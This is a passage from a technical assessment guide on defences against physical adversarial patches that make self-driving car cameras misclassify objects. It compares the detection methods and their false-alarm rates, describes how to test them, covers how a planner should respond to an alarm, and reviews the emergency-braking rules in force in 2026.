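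Better evidence comes from CARLA tests in which the attacker also falsified other sensors. False lidar data lowered the detection rate only to 97.9%, probably because the change in a box's size already reveals relative speed. A false ego speed lowered it to 85.3%, so the ego speed matters much more. The ego speed is also hard to falsify, since the attacker's device must be within a few centimetres of the car. When both were falsified, the rate was 72.7%, lower than for the network that read only boxes, so additional inputs help only while the attacker can't control them.

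In the road tests with a monitor and a projector, PercepGuard used the ego vehicle's speed and caught 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were pictures of people, shown while both vehicles drove at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It caught every adaptive attack, but if the real counts are near the smallest that fit the published percentages, only six adaptive attacks had fooled the detector. A defence that misses 39% of such attacks would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

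Checking an object's movement can expose a wrong class that seems plausible in a single frame. Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME, which checks whether an object fits the rest of the scene. If the detector labels a car ahead "person", SCEME can accept the label because a single frame could also show a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped car. SCEME's performance also varied with the number of objects in view, whereas PercepGuard needs only the object itself.

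### Whether the "person" has wheels

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence of the same name that checks an object's parts instead. A separate network searches the image for key points, such as a person's head and limbs or a vehicle's wheels and bumpers. VOGUES draws a box around each set of parts and tries to pair it with exactly one tracked object of the same class. The two boxes must overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5. If any object or set of parts is left unpaired, VOGUES raises an alarm.

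In the highway example, the detector reports a person, but the other network finds a bumper and wheels instead of limbs. The detector reports no vehicle that these parts could belong to. This contradiction does not depend on speed, so VOGUES could detect attacks in slow traffic, where PercepGuard is weak. VOGUES also checks how the parts move from frame to frame, because an attacker who forges them tends to produce impossible postures.

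Muller and colleagues designed VOGUES mainly against attacks on tracking, but they tested it on wrong classes as well. These are the results for vehicles when the attacker ignored the defence:

| Attack | Caught in recorded videos | Caught on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 100% | 33 of 36 |
| Track moved to the side | 100% | 30 of 33 |
| Tracks suppressed | 100% | Not tested |
| Vehicle hidden from the detector | 100% | Not tested |

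The identical results in the second column are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be. None of the attacks affected the network that finds the parts, so each test largely repeated the same measurement. On the road, VOGUES missed vehicles that were far away and in darkness.

In a direct comparison on attacks that made the detector classify stop signs as pedestrians, VOGUES caught 98.5% and PercepGuard caught 99%. PercepGuard caught none of the attacks that moved or suppressed tracks. An assessor should therefore check which type of attack a detection rate was measured on.

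Muller and colleagues state that VOGUES cannot detect invented objects, which may have realistic parts. For example, a picture of a person on the back of a truck has a head and limbs. If the detector reports both the truck and the person, every object has its expected parts, so VOGUES has no basis for an alarm. In Man and colleagues' road tests, PercepGuard caught 83% of such pictures shown on the monitor and all of those shown with the projector, so a car might benefit from both checks.

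The evidence that VOGUES resists adaptive attackers is weaker than the paper's headline claim. An attacker who could change any pixel always got past VOGUES. When Muller and colleagues limited the changes to surfaces that a projector could reach, in 40 simulated videos, the success rate fell by only 15%. On the road, VOGUES caught every adaptive attack that had fooled the perception software, but the researchers attribute this to a projector too weak to produce the pattern. The paper's figures for the extra effort an attacker needs are also inconsistent. The disturbance must be 30 times stronger according to the abstract, but the increase reported in the results is 49.9%.

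### Combining several cues and correcting the label

PercepGuard and VOGUES only raise an alarm. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, also try to recover the correct class. Their defence estimates each object's 3D box from the camera image and then collects four kinds of evidence:

- Size: how common the object's length, width and height are in each class.
- Texture: whether small areas of its surface resemble, for example, metal or cloth.
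- Behaviour: whether it turns, stops or changes lane as members of a class do.
- Interaction: whether others react to it, such as a car behind that matches its speed.

PhySense chooses the labels for all objects together. If y_k is the label of object k, it looks for the combination that maximises

Σ_k [A(y_k) + w(y_k) · B(y_k)] + Σ_(k,j) u(y_k, y_j)

A measures how well a label fits the object's size and texture, and B measures how well it fits the object's behaviour. The second sum covers pairs of interacting objects, and the weights w and u are learned in training. PhySense may thus correct the label of a car detected as a "person" because the object is 4 m long, keeps to its lane and has another car following it. If the label PhySense chooses differs from the detector's, it raises an alarm.

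All the main tests of PhySense used misclassification. On the nuScenes dataset with large patches, it detected 99.7% of wrong labels and restored the correct one for 98.3%, with 5.1% false alarms. The results in CARLA were similar. On the KITTI dataset, PhySense was almost perfect and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers also used KITTI and nuScenes to train the behaviour model, so the tests on these datasets may not be independent. The same results table lists a 5.4% rate of missed attacks for nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with 99.7% detection.

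Removing size from the evidence PhySense uses lowered its share of correct labels from 98.3% to 70.2%, a larger drop than for any other cue. Yet the most successful adaptive attack in the researchers' tests targeted texture and behaviour, and 12% of its patterns got past PhySense at least once. The figure was 7% for another attack, which used the final output of the whole defence.

Both relied on trial and error, because parts of PhySense do not provide the gradients an attacker would use to work out which way to change a pixel. Yu and colleagues concede that an attacker with unlimited time could do better. An obvious next test would target the network that estimates size, since its input is the same camera image the detector uses.

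Yu and colleagues also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3 and attacked the target vehicles in the recordings with prints, screens and projections. PhySense corrected slightly fewer labels than it did in the datasets, mainly because passing vehicles and people blocked the view. The researchers ran YOLOv3 on the videos, so the tests do not show how Tesla's own software would have classified the targets.

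*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) brings appearance and movement together earlier, inside one network. The network calculates class probabilities V from appearance and K from movement, and measures their disagreement as

E = D(K‖V) + D(V‖K), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P · log(P/Q)

and the sum runs over the classes. Take only two classes. If appearance gives "person" 90% and movement gives it 80%, E is about 0.08. If movement gives it only 10%, E is about 3.5. Above a set threshold, the system uses the label from movement.

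This raised the share of correctly restored labels on nuScenes from 86.5% to 92.1% and cut the calculation time from 42 milliseconds to 19. An adaptive attacker lowered the share to 72.4%. PhySense's own figure on nuScenes is 98%, higher than any of these, so the two tests probably differed in difficulty.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tracks small image features, such as corners, instead of using learned classes. It calculates from earlier frames where each feature should appear next, then measures the error. This takes less than 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But the researchers define misclassification as a wrong reading of traffic signs or lights, so the results provide little evidence about whether PhyScout would detect a car labelled "pedestrian".

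### When the attacker forges the movement too

The strongest published attack on these checks, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), targets drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the person's bounding box at a constant size in the image. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern. The tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the umbrella, and the drone flies closer to compensate.

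Xie and colleagues gave PercepGuard's published network the last ten boxes and counted an alarm whenever it inferred any class other than pedestrian. Across four trackers, the basic attack set off an alarm in 60.7% of cases on average. When the researchers computed patterns that also kept the shrunken box in the proportions of a person, the alarm rate fell to 2.8%. For one tracker, this change lowered the attack's success score only from 78.7% to 76.8%.

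VOGUES did better, but its alarm rate also fell, from 88.8% to 52.4%, when the pattern imitated a human pose as well. An ordinary umbrella set off an alarm in 66.3% of cases, so in this setting VOGUES could hardly distinguish one from an attack.

The 2.8% result does not apply directly to cars. The drone was following a real person and the attack did not change the class, so the false box only had to keep resembling a person's box. In the highway example, the box must resemble a person's while the object inside it moves like a car. The version of PercepGuard in these tests also did not use the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera, which is what reveals that a "person" is moving at 40 mph. An umbrella can also hide most of a person, while a patch usually leaves much of a car visible.

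The method does carry over. A printed pattern can control the shape and size of a box, and an attacker can optimise the pattern against the defence. The result for a network that reads only boxes could therefore fall below the 86% that Man and colleagues measured. FlyTrap gives no evidence about the version that also reads speed. Xie and colleagues argue that their approach could also defeat PhySense and PhyScout, but they did not test it against either.

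### Movement measured by another sensor

PercepGuard derives the object's movement from the same camera that the attacker disturbs. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) avoids this by measuring movement with radar. It describes a defence for harbours against uncrewed attack boats disguised as fishing or pleasure craft. A camera on the shore classifies each boat, and the defence checks whether its movement on radar matches how harmless boats of that class move.

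Reifschneider took recorded tracks of harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. For boats labelled "recreational" that headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, a limit on how quickly their distance to the site shrank caught 94% to 95% of them, while a limit on speed alone caught 12%. These simple limits worked better on direct approaches than fitted statistical models did. The test used tracks from ships' transponders as a substitute for radar, so it leaves out radar errors.

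Physical disguise was a more serious threat than printed patterns, which rarely changed a boat's class. The patterns hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

A car could use an equally simple rule that flags any object labelled "pedestrian" moving faster than about 12 m/s, roughly the top speed of the best sprinters. Radar or lidar gives the relative speed of the object ahead, and adding the car's own speed gives the object's speed over the ground. The rule would wrongly flag some people, such as those riding on an open truck, but it needs no training data, and a pattern on the camera image cannot change the radar measurement.

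The movement check is weak in slow traffic. A boat can also stay below Reifschneider's limits, but it then needs at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. In a traffic jam, the car ahead already moves at walking speed, so the attacker loses nothing by staying below the limit.

### How many false alarms a car would raise

If a defence wrongly flags 5% of objects, a car that tracks 200 objects an hour raises 10 false alarms an hour. With one real attack in 10,000 hours of driving, there would be 100,000 false alarms over the same period, so almost every alarm would be false even if the defence never missed an attack.

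The rate also depends heavily on the test. The table shows four measurements for PercepGuard.

| Test | False-alarm rate | Alarms per hour at 200 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on BDD100K | 5% | 10 |
| Trained and tested in CARLA | 8% | 16 |
| Trained in CARLA, tested on BDD100K | 17% | 34 |
| Comparison by Yu and colleagues | 23.3% | 47 |

Yu and colleagues found that PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. They suggest that gaps in a track made an object appear to jump, and so to move faster than it did. In the same comparison PercepGuard still caught 95.9% of attacks, so a buyer who saw only the detection rate would miss the problem.

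Two hundred objects an hour may be far too few. The part of BDD100K that Man and colleagues describe has about 130,000 objects in 1,600 videos of 40 seconds each. That is about 18 hours of video, with roughly 7,300 objects an hour. At a 5% false alarm rate, a car that checked all of them would raise about 365 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Many of these objects are distant or parked, and a real system could ignore them. But PercepGuard compares the classes again in every frame, so a long track has many chances to cause a false alarm.

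Muller and colleagues report a rate of 1.78% per recording, rather than per object, for VOGUES in driving. If their 1,600 recordings are the same 40-second videos, this is about 1.6 alarms an hour. That estimate may be unreliable, because their overall rate of 3.29% is higher than the rate for either of the two settings it combines.

A manufacturer can reduce the number of false alarms by treating cars, trucks and buses as one group, since Yu and colleagues found that PhySense mostly confused cars with trucks, which rarely affects the driving. It can also check only objects whose class would change the car's plan. If four of the 200 objects are reported as pedestrians in the lane, a 5% rate gives one false alarm every five hours.

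But the average rate may not apply to those four. Reifschneider's checks had a false-alarm rate of 4.9% overall and 12.3% for recreational boats, the class that the simulated attackers imitated. An assessor should ask for the rate among objects labelled "pedestrian", especially those in or near the lane.

Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If each check had a 5% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag 0.25% of objects, or one every two hours at 200 objects an hour. If each caught 86% of attacks, both would flag only 74% of them. Darkness or a blocked view can disturb both checks at once, so their errors would not be fully independent and the real number of false alarms would be higher.

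### Testing the defence on a particular car

The test should use the car's own tracker. Man and colleagues kept their tracks together by matching the detector's boxes to hand-labelled ones, which a car on the road doesn't have. With a tracker like Autoware's, which starts a new track when the label changes to "pedestrian", PercepGuard would lose the object's history and have to wait for enough new boxes. If the tracker keeps the history, PercepGuard can raise the alarm in the first wrong frame. A tester can compare the two cases by feeding the same false labels into the tracker with and without its class rule.

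The attacker in the test must be adaptive and know every part of the defence, including the thresholds. If a part provides no gradients, the tester can use a smooth approximation of it to compute the pattern, then test the pattern against the original part. It is also worth attacking one cue at a time, starting with the cue whose removal weakens the defence most, which for PhySense would be size.

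The report should give the attack's success rate against the detector and the defence's detection rate separately. A single escape rate, the share of attempts that fool the detector and get past the defence, can mislead. If an attack fools the detector in only 10% of cases, the escape rate can't exceed 10% even with no defence. The tester should also keep giving the attack more computing time until it stops improving. Otherwise, a low escape rate may only mean that the attack was stopped too early.

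Low speeds need a separate series of tests. The tester can start with both vehicles stationary and raise the speed in small steps to about 50 km/h, with the false label held constant. If the check is based on movement, the results show the speed below which its alarm becomes unreliable. The series should include a car creeping forward in a queue and a parked car that the ego vehicle passes. Man and colleagues suggest that a human driver could deal with such slow cases, but a driverless car has no one to do so.

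Driving in an unfamiliar region mainly raises the number of false alarms. The BDD100K dataset comes from the United States, and Man and colleagues advise against using a network trained on it in the United Kingdom without further training. Where traffic drives on the left, pedestrians and oncoming cars appear on opposite sides of the image. Other places have vehicles or crowds that the training data hardly contain. A tester should drive in each new region without any attack and count false alarms per hour for each class. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours, the car would have to drive about 300 hours without one.

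Finally, the tester should measure the delay from the first wrong label to the alarm, on the car's own computer and with all its other software running. Published computing times are short, at 37 milliseconds for PhySense and about 70 for the stages of VOGUES, but they don't include the time needed to collect enough frames. If the car starts to brake 0.2 seconds after the first wrong label and the alarm comes at 0.8 seconds, the car brakes for 0.6 seconds before the alarm. At 2.5 m/s², it loses 1.5 m/s in that time, which the driver behind may barely notice. At 8 m/s², it loses 4.8 m/s, or 17 km/h.

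## Decide how the car should act when the class is in doubt

A defence might raise an alarm because the detector has labelled the object ahead "pedestrian" although it moves like a car. If the self-driving car ignores the label and the alarm was false, it may kill someone. If it brakes hard, an attacker who wanted it to stop on the highway has succeeded, even though the defence detected the attack. Assessing a defence therefore requires knowing both its detection rate and what the planner does after an alarm.

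### A warning instead of an order to ignore the object

Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard send the planner an anomaly notice rather than an instruction to ignore the object, because some alarms will be false. If the 5% false-alarm rate applied to pedestrians, a planner that ignored every flagged object would ignore one real pedestrian in 20.

Programming the car to ignore flagged objects would also help attackers. They could make it overlook a real pedestrian just by disturbing the person's bounding box enough to set off the alarm, without having to hide the person from the detector.

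Man and colleagues don't specify what the notice should contain. An alarm alone gives the planner little information, so it would make sense to include both candidate classes, the confidence in each, the object's measured speed and how long the disagreement has lasted. They do suggest combining PercepGuard's confidence with cues such as shape and colour in a weighted vote on the class.

PhySense, the defence by Yu and colleagues, already proposes a corrected label. The planner should receive the original label too, because a wrong correction on its own would look as certain as a right one.

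### Follow the object by its measured speed

For an object in the ego vehicle's own lane, the planner can often do without the class.

| Object in the lane | If it is a person | If it is a vehicle | Response that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Moving at walking speed | Slow down and stay behind | Slow down and stay behind | Slow down and stay behind |
| Moving at 30 m/s | Impossible on foot | Follow | Follow |

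If the planner applies Autoware's following-distance formula to every class, it produces these responses. With the emergency values, an ego vehicle at 30 m/s needs 19 m behind an object moving at the same speed but 109 m behind one moving at 1.5 m/s, so it would start braking early for the slower object. A car labelled "pedestrian" would no longer fall into the gap between the cruising and stopping lists.

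The class matters more for objects beside the lane than for objects in it. A person waiting at the kerb and a signpost are both stationary, and the planner can predict only from the class that the person may step out. A planner could therefore use the class to add caution but never to reduce it. It would follow a fast "pedestrian" in its lane like any other moving object, and it would treat an object at a crossing as a person if the checks disagree about its class. An attacker could still make the car wait for parked vehicles near a crossing, but that is far less dangerous than making it brake hard on a highway.

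Some evidence suggests that a car can drive reasonably well without using classes in its forecasts. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares three forecasting methods, each connected to the same planner, in closed-loop simulations on the nuPlan benchmark. With forecasts 8 seconds ahead, the simplest method, which assumed that every object would keep its current velocity, achieved an overall driving score of 0.72. Trajectron++, a neural network that relies on each object's most likely class, scored 0.55. HAICU, a related network designed to use the probabilities of all classes, scored 0.79.

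The difference between 0.72 and 0.79 could be chance. Each score has a standard error of 0.04, and HAICU scored only 0.73 in another of the paper's tests, apparently with the same settings. The researchers also note that many nuPlan scenes contain objects moving at nearly constant velocity, which favours the simplest method. They tested no attacks.

### Forecast with several classes at once

In their 2022 paper on Apollo, Man and colleagues proposed a prediction module that either ignores the class or combines the paths predicted for each class, weighted by the confidence in that class. The second kind has to keep the paths separate rather than average them. Suppose the detector gives the car ahead a 70% probability of being a pedestrian and 30% of being a car. The module might predict that in 2 seconds it will be 3 m further along the road if it is a pedestrian and 60 m if it is a car. The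 weighted average is about 20 m, where neither a pedestrian nor the car would be.

HAICU, the forecasting model Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) presented in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, instead takes the class probabilities as input together with each object's position and speed. In tests on 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo, its forecasts over 3 seconds were off by 0.65 m on average, compared with 0.75 m for Trajectron++. A version that made a separate forecast for each type of object and weighted them by probability, much as Man and colleagues proposed, was off by 0.84 m. The researchers think the separate forecasts competed with each other during training.

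Class probabilities are useful only if they reflect real doubt, but detectors are often overconfident. In Lyft's dataset of 1,118 hours of driving, the most likely class had an average probability of more than 90%, although 2.1% of objects changed class while in view. One was a nearby car whose class changed to "pedestrian" in the middle of an intersection.

HAICU also relies on a wrong label if the label is certain enough. When Ivanovic and colleagues set the class of every object in a scene to "pedestrian" with full certainty, HAICU forecast walking speed for all of them, including moving cars. On a highway, such a forecast would make the car ahead seem about to stop suddenly. This kind of forecasting therefore helps when the detector is unsure, but not when an attack has made it confident in the wrong class. A movement check could help by lowering the probability of "pedestrian" before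 the forecast.

Even then, the planner may still brake. The one in Shah and colleagues' experiments must keep the risk of collision low on every path it considers, however unlikely the path is. A low weight for the pedestrian's path would not remove that requirement. (nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so the experiments also can't show whether using them improves driving.)

### What lidar and radar can confirm

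A radar speed measurement can rule out a person on foot on a highway, but not in a traffic jam.

Lidar adds information about shape, but less of it at long range. Suppose its beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally. At 40 m, about 13 beams hit the back of a car 1.8 m wide, and three or four hit a person 0.5 m wide. At 100 m, about five hit the car and one or two hit the person. A wide, flat surface at 40 m is therefore good evidence of a vehicle, but it doesn't rule out a person standing right behind it, loading the boot. If lidar detects no person far away, that is only weak evidence that no one is there, because lidar can miss pedestrians at a distance, as in the RoboTack experiments.

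Man and colleagues suggest checking the camera against lidar when an attack may have made an object vanish. Lidar then only has to show that something is there. When the class is wrong, both sensors already detect the object, so the check has to establish what it is. Either check assumes that the attacker has not disturbed both sensors.

An assessor should find out which decisions the second sensor can change. The car can reasonably follow a "pedestrian" if radar shows it moving at 30 m/s, but it would be dangerous for the car to dismiss a pedestrian detection merely because lidar also detects a vehicle nearby.

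### Brake gently while checking

Waiting for a wrong label to be corrected rarely works, even without an attacker. In the Lyft data, a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the class changes. While the class is in doubt, the car has to collect other evidence, such as how quickly the gap to the object is closing.

Waiting without braking, as Uber's test car did for a second, is also dangerous if the person is real. Suppose a person is standing 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes at once, it must slow at 3.2 m/s² to stop just short of the person. The table shows how hard it must brake if it checks the class first.

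| What the car does during the check | After a 0.5-second check | After a 1-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 4.2 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |

Gentle braking keeps almost all of the ego vehicle's room to stop. If the object turns out to be a car, the ego vehicle has slowed by only 9 km/h after a second, which most drivers behind can handle. Shah and colleagues' planner is similar. It chooses one immediate action for all the predicted paths and plans a different continuation for each.

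But the gentle braking needs a time limit because the lost speed adds up, as in the earlier *Road User Stop* calculation. An attacker could also set off the alarm repeatedly. If the same vehicle keeps triggering it, the ego vehicle can change lanes or fall back gradually. A larger gap gives it more room to stop and makes a pattern on the vehicle ahead less effective.

Handing control to a human driver is too slow as a first reaction. If the driver needs 5 seconds to take over, a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m first. A driverless car could pull over instead, which gets it out of fast traffic, but the attacker has still made it stop. With one false alarm every five hours, a robotaxi that drives 20 hours a day would also make four needless stops a day. Pulling over makes more sense when the doubt persists and the car can't get away from the suspicious vehicle.

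### An example with invented costs

Suppose a car with only a camera gets an alarm about a "pedestrian" in its lane. The object is either a person standing still, with probability p, or a car driving on at the ego vehicle's speed. For each response,

expected cost = p · (cost if it is a person) + (1 − p) · (cost if it is a car)

The penalties below are invented. The penalty for hitting a person is 600 units at 50 km/h, 700 at 58 km/h, 950 at 86 km/h and 1,000 at 108 km/h. Needless hard braking, at 8 m/s², has a penalty of 2 units in town and 50 on a highway because of the risk of a rear-end crash. A needless second of gentle braking has a penalty of 0.1 units in town and 1 on a highway. The example assumes that this second is long enough to identify the object, and that the car then brakes hard if necessary.

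Each cell gives the cost if the object is a person, then the cost if it is a car.

| Speed and gap | Drive on | Brake gently for a second, then decide | Brake hard at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, 30 m | 600 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 2 |
| 108 km/h, 100 m | 1,000 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 50 |
| 108 km/h, 40 m | 1,000 / 0 | 950 / 1 | 700 / 50 |

With the gaps in the first two rows, the car can still stop after one second of gentle braking, so gentle braking is the best response once p exceeds about 1 in 6,000 in town or 1 in 1,000 on the highway.

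At 108 km/h and 40 m, the car hits a real person whatever it does. Hard braking lowers the impact speed to 58 km/h, and a second of gentle braking followed by hard braking lowers it to 86 km/h. Now the best response depends much more on p:

| Probability of a person | Drive on | Brake gently, then decide | Brake hard at once | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.5 | 56.5 | Drive on |
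| 10% | 100 | 95.9 | 115 | Brake gently |
| 30% | 300 | 285.7 | 245 | Brake hard |

The best response changes at about 2% and 16%. If needless hard braking on a highway carried a penalty of 100 units instead of 50, the second threshold would rise to 28%. A manufacturer that uses such thresholds should be able to justify the penalties it assigns and show how much the thresholds depend on them.

The best choice also depends on how accurate the check is. If it wrongly cleared 1% of real people in the town scene, the loss from gentle braking would be about 6 units whenever the object was a person, and hard braking would be better for any p above 24%.

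A radar measurement would remove most of the difficulty. If it showed the object moving at 30 m/s, p would fall far below all of these thresholds and the car should follow. If it showed a stationary object, the car would have to stop whether the object was a person or a vehicle. The decision is hard when the gap is short, the car is moving fast and it has no reliable measurement of the object's speed, so a car that depends on cameras alone has good reason to keep a longer distance.

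### What the rules require in late 2026

The US standard for automatic emergency braking covers both halves of the dilemma but does not test for a wrong class. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the brakes to apply automatically when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h. For pedestrians, the upper limit is 73 km/h. In the prescribed tests, the car must not touch the vehicle or the pedestrian dummy.

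Under these ranges, a manufacturer could switch off emergency braking for pedestrians above 73 km/h and still comply. In the highway example, this would prevent the system from braking for a false pedestrian. But if the system chose the speed range by the object's class, a car ahead mislabelled as a pedestrian would also lose the emergency braking that the standard requires for vehicles. An assessor should check whether a wrong label can switch off braking in this way.

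The standard also limits false activation. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in another it passes between two parked cars, both at 80 km/h. In each test, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 m/s², to whatever the driver applies.

In its 2024 final rule, NHTSA called these tests only a baseline and said they could not rule out false activations. Industry groups objected that two scenarios reveal little about real driving, and one argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA kept both tests. It added that excessive false activations may count as a safety defect, so a manufacturer could face a recall even if its cars pass.

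Cars don't have to meet the standard yet. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. An industry group has challenged the standard in court, but the case was on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

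The UN adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety processes audited, run credible tests, present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). These reported duties are general and include no specific test for a wrong class that persists across frames, but an authority could still ask a manufacturer to cover the problem in its evidence.

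Shu (2026) writes in *Smart vehicle rules are tightening as certification shifts to systems* that vehicle approval is also expanding from parts to software, cybersecurity and checks of the full system. A cybersecurity approval is evidence of protection against this attack only if the manufacturer's threat analysis includes physical disturbances of the camera. An analysis limited to network intrusions would miss a pattern on the back of a truck, because the pattern does not break into any computer.

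An assessor can adapt the US tests to fill the gap. In one of them, the ego vehicle follows a lead car at 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m behind, until the lead car brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g. The assessor can repeat this test with the lead car's class changed to "pedestrian" in the object list. While the lead car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle should keep any braking below 0.25 g. Once the lead car brakes, the ego vehicle must not hit it. A planner that ignores the false pedestrian would pass the first part but hit the lead car when it brakes.
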